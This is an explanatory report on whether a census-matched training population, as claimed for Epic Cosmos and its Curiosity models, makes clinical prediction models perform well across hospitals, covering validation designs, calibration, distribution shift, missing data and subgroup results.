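# Does a training population that matches the census make a clinical prediction model work across care settings?

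## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that uses a patient's recorded data to estimate the probability of a condition or event. It may estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease already, or to die, return to hospital or develop a complication within a set time. Traditional models are regression equations with a handful of predictors, but developers increasingly apply machine learning to electronic health records (EHRs), which are care providers' digital records of visits, diagnoses, tests, orders and treatments.

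These records come from particular hospitals, practices and health systems (sites), but developers usually hope their models will be used at many more. One argument for wide use is demographic. The developers compare the shares of race, age and sex groups among their patients with those in the national census, find close agreement (a demographic match), and call the data representative. A current example is Epic Cosmos, a pool of de-identified records from health systems that use software from the American company Epic. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) call its US population "largely representative of U.S. census data", and Epic's *About Cosmos* page has a census comparison under the heading "Cosmos Is Representative".

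This section examines the claim that if a training sample resembles the nation in race, age and sex, a model trained on it should work wherever the nation's patients receive care. The claim uses a table of percentages to draw a conclusion about the model's accuracy in thousands of different places, and "work" can mean several things.

### Three readings of the claim

The national reading is that the model works on average across the country's patients. The group reading is that it works for each demographic group, such as Black, White, older and younger patients. The site reading is that it works at each hospital, practice or health system that uses it. A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs the site reading to be true, at least for its own site.

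The national and group readings can both hold while a model is badly wrong at individual hospitals. For example, two hospitals might have the same mix of race, age and sex, and a model might give 1,000 patients at each a 10% risk of some complication. Suppose 50 patients develop it at one hospital and 150 at the other, instead of the predicted 100 at each. Across both hospitals, that makes 200 patients in 2,000, exactly the predicted 10%. If the shortfall and the surplus are each spread evenly across all groups, the prediction is also right for every race, age band and sex.

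Conversely, a model can predict poorly at every hospital for a group that makes up 3% of patients everywhere, without much effect on any hospital's overall figures. Good overall performance at every site therefore does not show that the model works for each group.

The claim also has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, a demographic match guarantees that the model will work. In the weak form, a match gives some reason to expect better performance than an unmatched sample would deliver. On the site reading, a single model that was trained on well-matched data and clearly fails at one site is enough to refute the strong form. The weak form is harder to establish or refute, because testing it requires comparing matched and unmatched training data with other things held equal.

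The strong form is a bolder claim than even direct tests at other hospitals can support. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) write that each good result elsewhere makes success in an untested setting more likely, "although clearly there is no guarantee". Developers don't usually assert the strong form either. In *Curiosity-0826-4B*, Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) describe the newest model trained on Cosmos and call for validation in local settings before routine clinical use. But a hospital that skips its own check because a vendor's data look like the census is relying on the strong form, even if nobody has stated it.

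### What a model takes in and puts out

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt antibiotics and fluids reduce deaths, so hospitals want early warning. One widely used warning system is the Epic Sepsis Model version 2, which Epic released in 2022. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The model is an ensemble of decision trees with 66 inputs, which Epic derived from 900 candidate variables. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment. Epic recommended 25 as a starting threshold for evaluation, but each health system chooses its own.

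Sepsis models generally use vital signs, laboratory values, age, sex, chronic diseases and medications, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Predictive Modeling for Early Detection of Sepsis in Hospitalized Patients* (2025). Suppose a patient arrives with a fever. The record holds little more than an age, a pulse and a temperature, and the model's score is 8. An hour later the laboratory reports a high lactate level, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. The score rises to 31 and triggers the alert.

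Some of these inputs describe the patient's body and others describe what clinicians did. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020) describes a model designed to use both. Its inputs included vital signs and whether someone had measured lactate or given antibiotics, since clinicians often do these things because they already suspect sepsis. The outcome also depends on both the patient's body and clinicians' actions. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) counted a patient as having sepsis when a standard organ-failure score rose by at least two points around the time of a suspected infection. A suspected infection meant a culture of a body fluid together with at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient for whom nobody orders a culture cannot meet the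 definition, however ill the patient is.

If race, age and sex were all among the model's 66 inputs, comparing the training population with the census would not directly check the other 63.

A hospital has to learn from its own records what risk goes with each sepsis score, because a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. Other models do produce probabilities, including the Curiosity models trained on Cosmos. These are foundation models, large models trained on many records for general use and then applied to many prediction tasks. To estimate a patient's risk of death, Nagarathnam and colleagues had the model generate 60 possible continuations of the patient's record. If 12 of the 60 contain a death within the period of interest, the predicted risk is 20%.

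### Ranking, probabilities and false alarms

Evaluators commonly report how well a model ranks patients, usually as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, explain the AUROC as the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, suppose a model gives scores of 80 and 40 to two patients who develop sepsis, and 60, 20 and 10 to three who do not. Pairing each patient with sepsis with each patient without it makes six pairs. The patient with 80 outranks all three patients without sepsis, and the patient with 40 outranks two of them. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83.

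A model's AUROC depends on both the model and the case mix, which is the make-up of a site's patients by illness, severity and other characteristics. When patients are much alike, their estimated risks are also alike, so it is harder to separate those at higher risk from the rest (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*). The same model can therefore have a lower AUROC on a ward full of frail elderly patients than in a mixed emergency department, even if nothing is wrong with its formula.

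Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should have the outcome. If only 10 do, the model overestimates their risk by a factor of two. A model can be right on average and still be poorly calibrated, for instance when its predictions are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones, so that the errors cancel.

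A model can rank patients by risk well and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 100 patients and a 40% risk for each of another 100, and that 10 of the first group and 40 of the second fall ill. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.70 (counting ties as half). Doubling every prediction, to 20% and 80%, keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.70, but the model now predicts 100 cases when only 50 occur. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, they treat 100 patients under the original model and all 200 under the doubled one.

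Clinicians notice an alert's positive predictive value (PPV) most directly. PPV is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and it depends heavily on how common the outcome is. Suppose an alert is equally accurate at separating sick from well patients at two hospitals, catching 80% of those who develop sepsis and wrongly flagging 10% of those who do not. At the first hospital, 100 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, so the alert flags 80 of them along with 90 others, for a PPV of 47%. At the second, only 20 of 1,000 do, so it flags 16 of them along with 98 others, for a PPV of 14%. Tuttle and colleagues convert PPV into false alerts per true alert with the formula (1 − PPV)/PPV, which gives about one at the first hospital and about six at the second.

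A model that updates its score every 15 minutes produces 192 scores for a patient who stays two days, so an evaluation has to specify how to use them. Tuttle and colleagues distinguish two methods. A patient-level evaluation takes one score per stay, which is the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. A prediction-level evaluation checks repeatedly during the stay whether sepsis followed within a fixed time, such as eight hours. The two methods can give very different figures for the same model, so a fair comparison between hospitals has to use the same method.

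### Testing on new patients and new sites

Riley and colleagues define external validation as an evaluation in a different but relevant dataset that was not used to build the model. The evaluator applies the model without refitting it. This matters for the sepsis alert because hospitals can have it adjusted to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues evaluated versions that each health system had adjusted in this way, whereas Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the unadjusted alert. Only Tuttle and colleagues' design shows how a model performs at a new site before any local adjustment.

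External validation assesses two properties of a model. Generalisability is whether the model keeps its performance in the population and settings it is meant for. Transportability is whether it keeps its performance at a site separate from those that supplied its training data. Authors draw the boundary between the two differently. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a heart-disease model built on hospital patients in Manchester. The review treats using the model in all British hospitals as a matter of generalisability, and using it in general practice as a matter of transportability. Under the broader definition above, using it in a Leeds hospital that supplied no training data is also a matter of transportability. This definition fits the site reading better.

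Much depends on how a developer divides the data into a part for training and a part for testing.

A random split assigns patients by chance, so the two parts come out nearly identical. *Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm* (2026), a study of opioid use disorder, divided patients from one Florida research network into three samples with mean ages of 53.1, 53.0 and 53.0 years. Patients from a second health system had a mean age of 58.9, and about 90% of them were White, against 69% in Florida. Pooling many hospitals before a random split does not change this, because the same hospitals still appear on both sides. For this reason, the review *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026), which covers models for a gallbladder operation, classes such tests as internal validation. Nagarathnam and colleagues likewise divided the Cosmos records by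 patient, with 172 million for training and 19.1 million for testing. A test of this kind provides evidence about the national reading of the claim, for the health systems in the pool. Even for those systems, it may add little. Collins and colleagues argue that a very large sample leaves hardly any risk of overfitting (fitting a model to accidents of its training patients), so the held-back patients yield no new information.

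Splitting data by time means training the model on earlier patients and testing it on later ones. This can reveal the effects of new treatments or changes in how data are recorded, but the hospitals usually stay the same. *Deep learning to predict emergency department revisit using static and dynamic features* (2025) places this method between internal and external validation, while the review *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (2022) calls it a weak form of validation.

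A split by site keeps whole hospitals or regions out of training and tests the model on them. Of the three designs, this one tests the site reading. A single held-out hospital gives only one result, so Collins and colleagues recommend holding out each site in turn, a procedure called internal-external cross-validation. For example, the developers of a British model for patients with covid-19 had data from nine regions. They built the model on eight, tested it on the ninth, and repeated this until they had used every region as the test. The spread of the nine results matters as much as their average, because the average alone tests only the national reading.

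### How data differ between sites

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Covariate shift is a change in how common each patient profile is, while the risk for a given profile stays the same. Concept shift is a change in the risk that goes with the same recorded profile. The sepsis alert faces covariate shift at a hospital that admits more elderly patients with pneumonia than the training hospitals did, provided that such patients run the same risk there as elsewhere. Concept shift can occur between two hospitals whose patients have the same mix of race, age and sex. If clinicians at one hospital order a lactate test only for patients who look gravely ill, and clinicians at the other order it for everyone with a fever, the same lactate entry in the record goes with a high risk of sepsis at the first hospital and a much lower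 one at the second.

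## What demographic comparisons with the census show

Epic Cosmos gathers records from more than 330 health organisations and merges those that belong to the same patient. In *Advancing Real-World Evidence Generation*, Howat, Martell and colleagues (2026) compared its roughly 298 million US patients with the census, which covers a national population of about 335 million. With numbers that large, chance cannot explain any visible difference between the two populations.

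### The Cosmos figures

The comparison covers race, age, sex, Hispanic ethnicity, health insurance and the Social Vulnerability Index, which ranks areas by income, housing, transport and similar conditions. The table below gives a selection of the results. The first two columns of figures exclude patients with no recorded answer, whose share of the full dataset is in the last column.

| Characteristic | Cosmos, US patients | Census | No answer recorded |
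|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.11% | 75.44% | 14.70% (race) |
| Black or African American | 16.29% | 16.38% | |
| Asian | 4.85% | 8.56% | |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.04% | 2.48% | |
| Other race | 12.64% | 2.18% | |
| Hispanic or Latino | 15.64% | 18.73% | 20.32% |
| Female | 52.48% | 50.76% | 0.02% |
| Aged 0–15 | 13.69% | 18.60% | about 0% |
| Aged 75 and over | 13.69% | 6.68% | about 0% |
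| Living in the most vulnerable quarter of areas | 22.60% | 24.96% | 53.24% |
| Covered by Medicaid | 20.34% | 20.94% | 43.00% |

The Black shares in Cosmos and the census differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the shares covered by Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) differ by less than one point. But the Asian share in Cosmos is little more than half the census share, and the share of American Indians and Alaska Natives is less than half. "Other" race is nearly six times as common in Cosmos. Some patients recorded as "other" might have chosen a specific race on a census form, so part of the Asian shortfall may come from how clinics record race. Howat and colleagues call the two distributions similar, but they set no threshold for how close two figures must be.

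Older people see doctors more often, but that cannot explain the gap at the top of the age range. The percentages imply about 41 million Cosmos patients aged 75 or over, while the census figures imply only about 22 million such people in the whole country. Many of the extra records probably belong to patients who have died. Cosmos consistently captures deaths inside healthcare facilities but can miss deaths elsewhere, such as at home (Nagarathnam et al.). Duplicates may add to the excess, since Cosmos merges two records only where the participating organisations have already linked them.

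The insurance figures are also hard to reconcile with the ages. Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, covers 15.70% of Cosmos patients and 18.37% of the nation. Cosmos has twice the national share of people over 75, so its Medicare coverage should be higher than the nation's. Insurance data are missing for 43% of Cosmos patients, and the most likely explanation is that many of the oldest patients are among them.

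Epic describes Cosmos as "a representative sample of patients who seek healthcare". The census also includes people who never see a doctor, so a perfect sample of patients would differ from it, most obviously by being older. Testing Epic's claim requires comparing Cosmos with people who use healthcare, because a close match with the census neither confirms nor refutes it.

### Patients with no recorded answer

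Leaving out patients with no recorded race does not distort the comparison if they resemble the other patients. The table does not show whether they do, and the close match for Black patients depends on it. Across the full dataset, 13.80% of patients have Black recorded as a race and 14.70% have no race recorded. If 10% of the patients with no recorded race are Black, the true share is about 15.3%, and if 25% are, it is about 17.5%. Either figure would still be fairly near the census, but the apparent agreement to within a tenth of a point would be a coincidence that depended on which patients reported their race.

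The problem is worse for social vulnerability, where the comparison covers less than half of the patients. Howat and colleagues warn that analyses may be biased by items recorded for only some patients, such as social circumstances. The gaps may also differ between hospitals. If one health system asks every patient about ethnicity and another rarely asks, the Cosmos percentages describe the first system's patients much better than the second's.

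The comparison also counts age, sex and ethnic groups separately, so it does not show, for example, how many Asian women over 75 are in the data.

Howat and colleagues also caution that documentation, workflow and coding vary between health systems, even though all of them use Epic's software. These differences can cause concept shift without changing any percentage in the census comparison. They also note that a rise in a condition may reflect a change in billing practice rather than more illness. Patients of hospitals that use other software appear in Cosmos only if they also visit a participating hospital, and people who have little contact with healthcare may be under-represented. Howat and colleagues recommend more research on whether Cosmos reflects the national burden of particular diseases, and they call for validation and local adaptation before hospitals deploy tools derived from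 it.

### From Cosmos to the Curiosity models

The census comparison matters most for the Curiosity models, because Epic did not train its sepsis alerts on all of Cosmos. Waxler and colleagues introduced the first Curiosity model as Comet. They described its training data as "broad, rich, representative, and real" but acknowledged some variation from national statistics.

However, the census comparison covers a different set of patients from the one used to train the model. Waxler and colleagues kept only people who were at least 18 on 1 January 2012 and who later had two successive face-to-face visits within a two-year period. This left 118 million of the more than 300 million patients in Cosmos.

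Taken literally, the age rule excludes everyone born after 1 January 1994, so the youngest patients were 31 when the data ended in April 2025. The model therefore learned about 20-year-olds only from records made in 2014 or earlier. A hospital using it for a 20-year-old today would be relying on patterns of care from more than a decade ago, regardless of the share of young adults in Cosmos.

The rule about repeated visits was meant to remove patients who get most of their care outside Cosmos and whose records therefore have large gaps. It also made the data more complete, with race missing for 5.6% of the remaining patients instead of 14.7%. But many people arrive at an emergency department with no previous visits on record, and the rule removed those who never came back.

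The filtered population is also further from the census than Cosmos as a whole on two measures that can be compared directly. Among patients with a recorded ethnicity, the Hispanic share is 11.7%, compared with 15.6% in all of Cosmos and 18.7% in the census. Women make up 54.9% of the filtered population, compared with 52.5% of Cosmos and 50.8% of the census. Leaving out children could explain part of the drop in the Hispanic share, because the US Hispanic population is younger than average. Race is harder to compare because Waxler and colleagues counted only the first race in each record, while Howat and colleagues counted up to six.

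Selecting patients for a study can make the sample less like the census than the database it came from. In *Epidemiology of Cancer‐Associated Venous Thromboembolism Across the United States*, Lam, Ryu and colleagues (2026) used Cosmos to measure how often people with newly diagnosed cancer develop blood clots in their veins. They chose Cosmos partly because it resembles the census, but then kept only organisations with complete and continuous cancer records, and only patients with repeated cancer diagnoses and enough follow-up. The final group of 1.6 million patients, from 173 health systems, was 80.7% White and 5.6% Hispanic, and about 10% lived in rural areas, compared with 20% of the nation. Some of the difference reflects the disease, because cancer patients are mostly older (their median age was 66) and older Americans are more often White. But Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the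 group may not fully represent the US population.

Most prediction models are trained on a selected group, because developers need patients with a particular condition and enough history to learn from. To claim a demographic match, developers have to compare the selected patients with the people who have that condition instead of the whole population.

For the newest Curiosity model, Nagarathnam and colleagues used a broader population of 191 million patients, including 49 million under 18. Among patients with a recorded race, the share whose first recorded race is Black rose from 14.5% in the earlier model's data to 16.4%, the same as the census figure. Race is missing for 13.5% of the 191 million patients, close to the level in Cosmos as a whole.

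The newer model also predicts better on some tasks. Its AUROC for predicting adult readmission within 30 days of discharge was 0.799, compared with 0.772 for the earlier model. This is not clear evidence for the weak form of the claim, that a closer match improves performance, because the models differ in other ways. The newer one has about four times as many parameters, can process twice as much of a patient's history, and uses blood pressure, weight and other information that the earlier one lacked. Nagarathnam and colleagues say that their comparisons do not separate the effect of the richer data from changes in model size and training.

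### What the held-back patients can show

Waxler and colleagues randomly assigned 90% of patients to training and the other 10% to evaluation. They tested the models on 78 tasks, including predicting new diagnoses, complications of existing diseases and length of hospital stay. For comparison, they trained separate models for individual tasks.

The largest Comet model matched or beat these specialised models on most tasks. For predicting return to hospital within 30 days, its AUROC was 0.770, compared with 0.718 for the best specialised model. It did worse at predicting heart attacks within three years among patients treated for high cholesterol, where its AUROC was 0.842, compared with 0.878. The specialised models were trained on the same pool of patients as Comet, so these comparisons do not show which kind of model would perform better at a hospital outside that pool.

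These results are good for new patients at health systems that had already supplied training data, but they don't show that the demographic match helped. A random split makes the test patients resemble the training patients, whatever the demographics of the pool. A model trained on patients from ten hospitals in one city, with a population nothing like the nation's, could do equally well on a random 10% of patients held out from those hospitals.

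The results also don't show how performance varied between the health systems in the pool. The readmission test used 10,000 hospital stays, of which 10.7% led to a return within 30 days. If those stays were spread evenly over the 310 health systems then in Cosmos, each system would have about 32 stays and three or four readmissions, far too few to judge a model at any one of them. The full set of 11.8 million held-back patients would give about 38,000 per system on average, enough for separate results at many of them.

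Calibration raises the same difficulty. Waxler and colleagues checked how well the largest model predicted the number of visits a patient would make in the next year. The predicted chance of having no office visits differed from the observed frequency by about four percentage points on average. That error is fairly small across the pool, but errors at individual health systems may be larger, since office visits depend on local conditions such as appointment wait times.

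Testing a model on entirely new sites looks feasible. About 69 million of the 118 million patients had records from only one organisation, so a developer could keep all the patients of some organisations out of training. The developer would have to handle patients with records from several organisations more carefully, because their histories could carry information from a held-out hospital into the training data. Lam and colleagues selected organisations by how complete their records were, which suggests that researchers can already separate Cosmos data by source. Waxler and colleagues also cite an external validation of a score for clots in cancer patients that covered 150 healthcare organisations.

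The evaluation did not split the data by time either. Predictions of new diseases, for example, started from dates between 2020 and 2022, but the training patients' records ran to April 2025. The model had therefore learned from the treatments and coding practices of the period it was predicting. Waxler and colleagues leave a test on later years to future work.

The paper does little to test performance and calibration within particular demographic groups, and leaves this for future work. An appendix reports the largest model's AUROC by demographic group for five of the 78 tasks, but not its calibration.

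Nagarathnam and colleagues reported some of their results by age. The AUROC for sickle cell crisis, a painful complication of an inherited blood disease, ranged from 0.820 to 0.847 across age bands in children and was 0.915 in adults. For return to hospital within 30 days, it was 0.718 in newborns and 0.854 in children aged two to five, even though the training data included 11.3 million newborns, the largest age band among the children. The lower AUROC may partly mean that newborns are harder to tell apart by risk, but it shows that large numbers in the training data do not ensure equal performance.

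The newer model also predicts death, so missing death records are a problem here too. For adults leaving an outpatient appointment, its AUROC for a recorded death within a year was 0.921. Suppose that 10 of every 100 such patients die at each of two equally large health systems, but the first system records nine of those deaths and the second records five. A model calibrated to their combined records would predict seven deaths per 100 patients at both. This is lower than the first system's recorded rate, higher than the second's, and lower than the true rate at both. Incomplete recording causes these errors, regardless of the patients' race, age and sex.

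Researchers at organisations in Cosmos have had access to the earlier Curiosity models since February 2026, so they could test them at their own hospitals. Neither Waxler and colleagues nor Nagarathnam and colleagues report results for individual hospitals.

### Comparing diseases and treatments

A comparison is more informative when it includes clinical facts as well as demographics. *Generalizability of an EHR-network dataset to the United States for cardiovascular disease* (Shah, Peterson and colleagues, 2023) compared Cerner Real-World Data, a pool of records built around another vendor's software, with the National Inpatient Sample, a nationally representative database of hospital stays. The study covered adults in hospital for a heart attack, heart failure or a stroke in 2017 and 2018. The Cerner data had about 117,000 stays for heart attack, 188,000 for heart failure and 94,000 for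 stroke.

Comparing hospital patients with other hospital patients who have the same condition avoids one weakness of the census comparison. Demographics were similar in the two sources, except that the Cerner data had too few Hispanic patients. In-hospital death rates and lengths of stay were also similar for all three conditions. Among heart attack patients, the rates of the two main procedures, bypass surgery and opening blocked arteries with a catheter, were similar too.

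The Cerner patients had slightly more coexisting illnesses on record. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the longer history available for each patient, which gives more chances to find an earlier diagnosis. A prediction model that uses past diagnoses could therefore estimate a higher risk for one patient than for another who is equally healthy but has a shorter record.

Some studies have also checked the clinical data in Cosmos. According to Howat and colleagues, transplant patients in Cosmos closely resemble those in the national transplant registry, demographically and clinically. Lam and colleagues compared cancer patients in Cosmos with the national cancer registry. Five-year survival for the earliest stage was 89.8% in Cosmos and 90.0% in the registry, even though the Cosmos group's ethnic make-up differed substantially from the national figures. For cancer that had spread, survival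 was between 37.1% and 46.2% in Cosmos, depending on how they identified it, and 33.0% in the registry. They regard these figures as similar, but deaths missing from Cosmos would make survival there look higher than it was. Waxler and colleagues, however, cite research that found fewer cases of lupus in Cosmos than expected, and survival results for another disease that did not make sense.

Clinical checks matter because illness often affects risk far more than demographics do. In Lam and colleagues' study, 12.0% of patients with pancreatic cancer developed a clot within a year, compared with 1.1% of those with prostate cancer. Race made a much smaller difference, with Black patients developing clots at 1.35 times the rate of White patients after adjustment for other factors. A hospital that specialises in pancreatic surgery could therefore have the same racial mix as a neighbouring hospital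 but several times as many clots among its cancer patients.

Even a good clinical match is usually a match between averages. Shah and colleagues compared pooled hospital stays, so high death rates at some hospitals could offset low rates at others. They also excluded 33 of the 86 health systems because of possible data quality problems. Those 33 accounted for only about 11% of the stays, so on average they were about a fifth the size of the 53 that remained. The data that matched the nation so well would therefore include few small health systems with patchy records.

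## The case for representative training data

Developers have good reasons to want every demographic group in their training data, even though matching the census leaves much unchecked. If a group contributes few patients, a model is likely to predict less accurately for that group, and its developers are less likely to notice. This argument mainly supports the group reading of the claim, but it also matters for the site reading because a group that is small nationally can make up most of the patients at a particular hospital.

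### How under-representation leads to errors

Estimates based on few patients are noisy. If 10% of patients with a certain profile develop a complication, a developer with records of 5,000 such patients will usually estimate the risk at between 9.2% and 10.8%. With only 50 records, the estimate could easily fall between 2% and 18%. In practice a model also draws on patients with partly similar profiles, which steadies the estimate but helps only if the same risk factors work in much the same way in both groups.

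*Effective sample size* (2023) proposes a measure of this noise for individual patients. A patient's effective sample size is the number of people with the same characteristics whose average outcome would be as precise an estimate as the model's prediction. A doctor could tell a patient that a prediction is "effectively based on 55 patients like you". The number was very small for some patients even when developers had data on 23,000 people. Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, warn that this uncertainty can make a model less useful and less fair. They add that current sample-size guidelines for models of continuous outcomes, such as blood pressure, do not explicitly address it.

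Small groups also have little influence on what a model learns, because training usually minimises the average error across all patients. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same raised laboratory value, and the risk is 10% for the 950 from one group and 30% for the 50 from another. If nothing else in the record distinguishes the groups, the model has to give all of them the same prediction, and the one with the lowest average squared error is 11%. That is close to the larger group's true risk but only just over a third of the smaller group's.

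Equal numbers alone would not solve this problem. With 500 patients from each group, the best single prediction would be 20%, which is ten points too high for one group and ten points too low for the other. To predict both groups' risks correctly, the model needs an input that distinguishes them. It can then learn the 30% risk, but only from the smaller group's patients, so the training data must include enough of them.

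Finally, a group that is scarce in the training data is usually scarce in the test data too, since developers tend to draw both from the same pool. Estimates of the model's performance for that group can then be very imprecise. In *Unsupervised Coverage Sampling to Enhance Clinical Chart Review Coverage* (2025), a study of algorithms that identify a condition from health records, one algorithm's AUROC was 0.730 for 211 Black patients (95% confidence interval 0.660 to 0.791). For 12 patients of "other" races it was 0.611 (0.222 to 0.944), so the algorithm could be anything from useless to excellent for this group. The sample included only one Asian patient, too few to calculate an AUROC.

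Estimates of a model's performance remain somewhat uncertain even for fairly large groups. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (2026) evaluates a model that uses electrocardiograms instead of health records, but the same statistical reasoning applies. The confidence interval for the AUROC was 0.010 wide for 31,775 White patients and 0.047 wide for 1,486 Asian patients.

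### Numbers and shares

All three problems depend partly on how many patients each group contributes, but a census comparison measures only each group's share. In *Computational strategic recruitment for representation and coverage*, Borza, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish representation, defined as similarity to the census, from coverage, defined as having enough people in even the smallest group. They measure coverage by how close a dataset is to having equal numbers in every group.

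Their example is All of Us, an American research programme that collects health data from volunteers nationwide. Among its roughly 270,000 participants at sites that supply health records, 0.23% were Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, compared with 0.24% in the census. The shares nearly match, but the programme's share amounts to only 630 people. Dividing them by sex and into three age bands leaves about 105 in each group on average, and a developer studying an uncommon disease might find only a few cases.

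All of Us deliberately recruited some groups well above their national share. Black participants made up 23.84% of its sample, compared with 13.22% of the census population that Borza and colleagues used. They found that, for part of the programme's history, this policy improved coverage but made the sample less like the national population. A developer worried about noisy predictions for small groups should therefore often prefer a sample that does not match the census.

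A very large dataset can also include enough patients from an underrepresented group to train a model. American Indians and Alaska Natives make up less than half as large a share of Cosmos as of the census, but they still number more than two million. A model trained on all of those patients should have little trouble with noise when predicting a common outcome. Having too few patients is a much bigger concern for a model built at one hospital or for a rare disease.

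### What subgroup studies have found

If scarcity were the main reason for poor predictions, models should generally do worst for the smallest groups. Recent results are more mixed.

Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, trained a model on the diagnoses and prescriptions of patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans. Women made up 13% of the 210,848 patients used for development and only 505 of the 18,126 cancer cases. Black patients contributed 3,038 cases and made up 17% of patients with a recorded race, more than their share of the US population. Yet the AUROC was higher in women than in men, and lower in Black patients than in White patients. The evaluation data included only 45 women with cancer, so the result for women is imprecise. The lower AUROC in Black patients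 is harder to attribute to a shortage of data.

A model can also perform very differently on groups of similar size. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) tested a model that predicts death within 30 days from the first six hours of an intensive care stay. Its AUROC was 0.955 for 1,968 patients aged 18 to 49 and 0.853 for 1,840 patients aged 80 or over. The oldest patients had the highest death rate, at 17.1%, so case mix may explain part of the gap. The model was miscalibrated for other groups, by 2.4 percentage points for Black patients and by 3.0 points, in the opposite direction, for patients of other or unknown race.

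A model can even appear to perform better for a small group because that group is disadvantaged. Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, studied a model that predicts which patients will still be filling opioid prescriptions three to six months after surgery. Only 1,175 of the 24,040 patients were Black, but the AUROC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients. A second opioid model also had a higher AUROC for Black patients (0.71 against 0.59 for White patients), though chance could explain that difference.

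Ladhania and colleagues then matched each Black patient in the test data with one or two White patients who had similar characteristics, such as age, pain and other illnesses. The model's AUROC for the matched White patients rose to 0.88 or 0.89, and the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. Black patients varied more in their risk, which made them easier to rank. Their higher AUROC therefore came largely from the case mix, and Ladhania and colleagues argue that it may reflect unequal health and access to care. They recommend a matched analysis alongside any comparison of AUROCs between groups. Without one, a small group's higher or lower AUROC is weak evidence about whether under-representation harmed that group.

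Changing the training data while testing on the same hospital gives a more direct answer. Tan, Shen and Chen did this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), using intensive care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital and tested them on 400 others from the same hospital. They then added 1,000 patients from another hospital to the training data and measured the change in accuracy for each racial group.

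Raising a group's share of the training data did not reliably improve accuracy for that group, even when only patients from that group were added. Adding more patients did not consistently bring larger gains. On average, adding data from the best choice of extra hospital raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 percentage points, while adding data from the worst lowered it by 4.1. At one hospital, adding data from any of the others improved accuracy for White and Black patients but nearly always reduced it for patients of other races.

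A better guide was whether the new data brought the model's rate of positive predictions for a group closer to the group's true rate. This is partly arithmetic, because if 20% of a group have the outcome and a model predicts it for 30%, at least 10% of its predictions for that group must be wrong. Still, the result suggests that it matters how common the outcome is in the added data, which a table of race, age and sex does not show.

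These results are only slight evidence against the weak form of the claim. At some of the hospitals, only about 2% of patients were Black, so a test set of 400 would contain about eight Black patients, too few to detect a modest benefit. The extra patients also came from another hospital, so their records reflected that hospital's practices. Tan and colleagues therefore tested what usually happens when developers pool records, not what would happen if a hospital could add more of its own patients from an under-represented group.

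### The kidney model trained on veterans

The best-known model trained on an unbalanced sample predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that often affects people already in hospital. Google's AI company DeepMind and the VA presented it in 2019, after training it on the records of 703,782 VA patients. According to the review *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology* (2026), the model predicted 55.8% of kidney injuries among hospital patients up to 48 hours before clinicians would recognise them, with an AUROC of 0.921. Only 6.38% of the patients were women, and the developers reported that the model performed worse for women.

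In *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems* (2022), Cao and colleagues at the University of Michigan reconstructed aspects of the DeepMind model, as the university's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* describes. They used data from 278,813 stays at 118 VA hospitals and 165,359 stays at Michigan's academic medical centre, which had a better balance of men and women than the VA hospitals.

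The reconstructed model did worse for women than for men in both places. For the most severe stage of kidney injury, Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women* reports an AUROC of about 0.84 for men and 0.71 for women. *Google's kidney damage AI yields inferior results in women* (Fischer, 2022) reports that the model also overestimated women's risk in some circumstances.

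Cao and colleagues then used data from Michigan to extend the model from 160 decision trees to 170. This small addition improved the model's overall performance at Michigan and largely closed the gap between the sexes there. Taken alone, these results support using representative data.

But the extended model did not improve predictions for women in the VA. Among veterans, its AUROC for the most severe injuries was just under 0.83 for men and around 0.69 for women, so the gap widened slightly. If a shortage of women had been the whole problem, adding the women from Michigan should have improved predictions for women in the VA as well.

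The repair at Michigan is also hard to interpret. The new data contained a higher share of women and also came from the health system where Cao and colleagues then tested the model, so either change, or both, could explain the improvement. Adding more women from the VA, or only men from Michigan, would have helped separate the two explanations.

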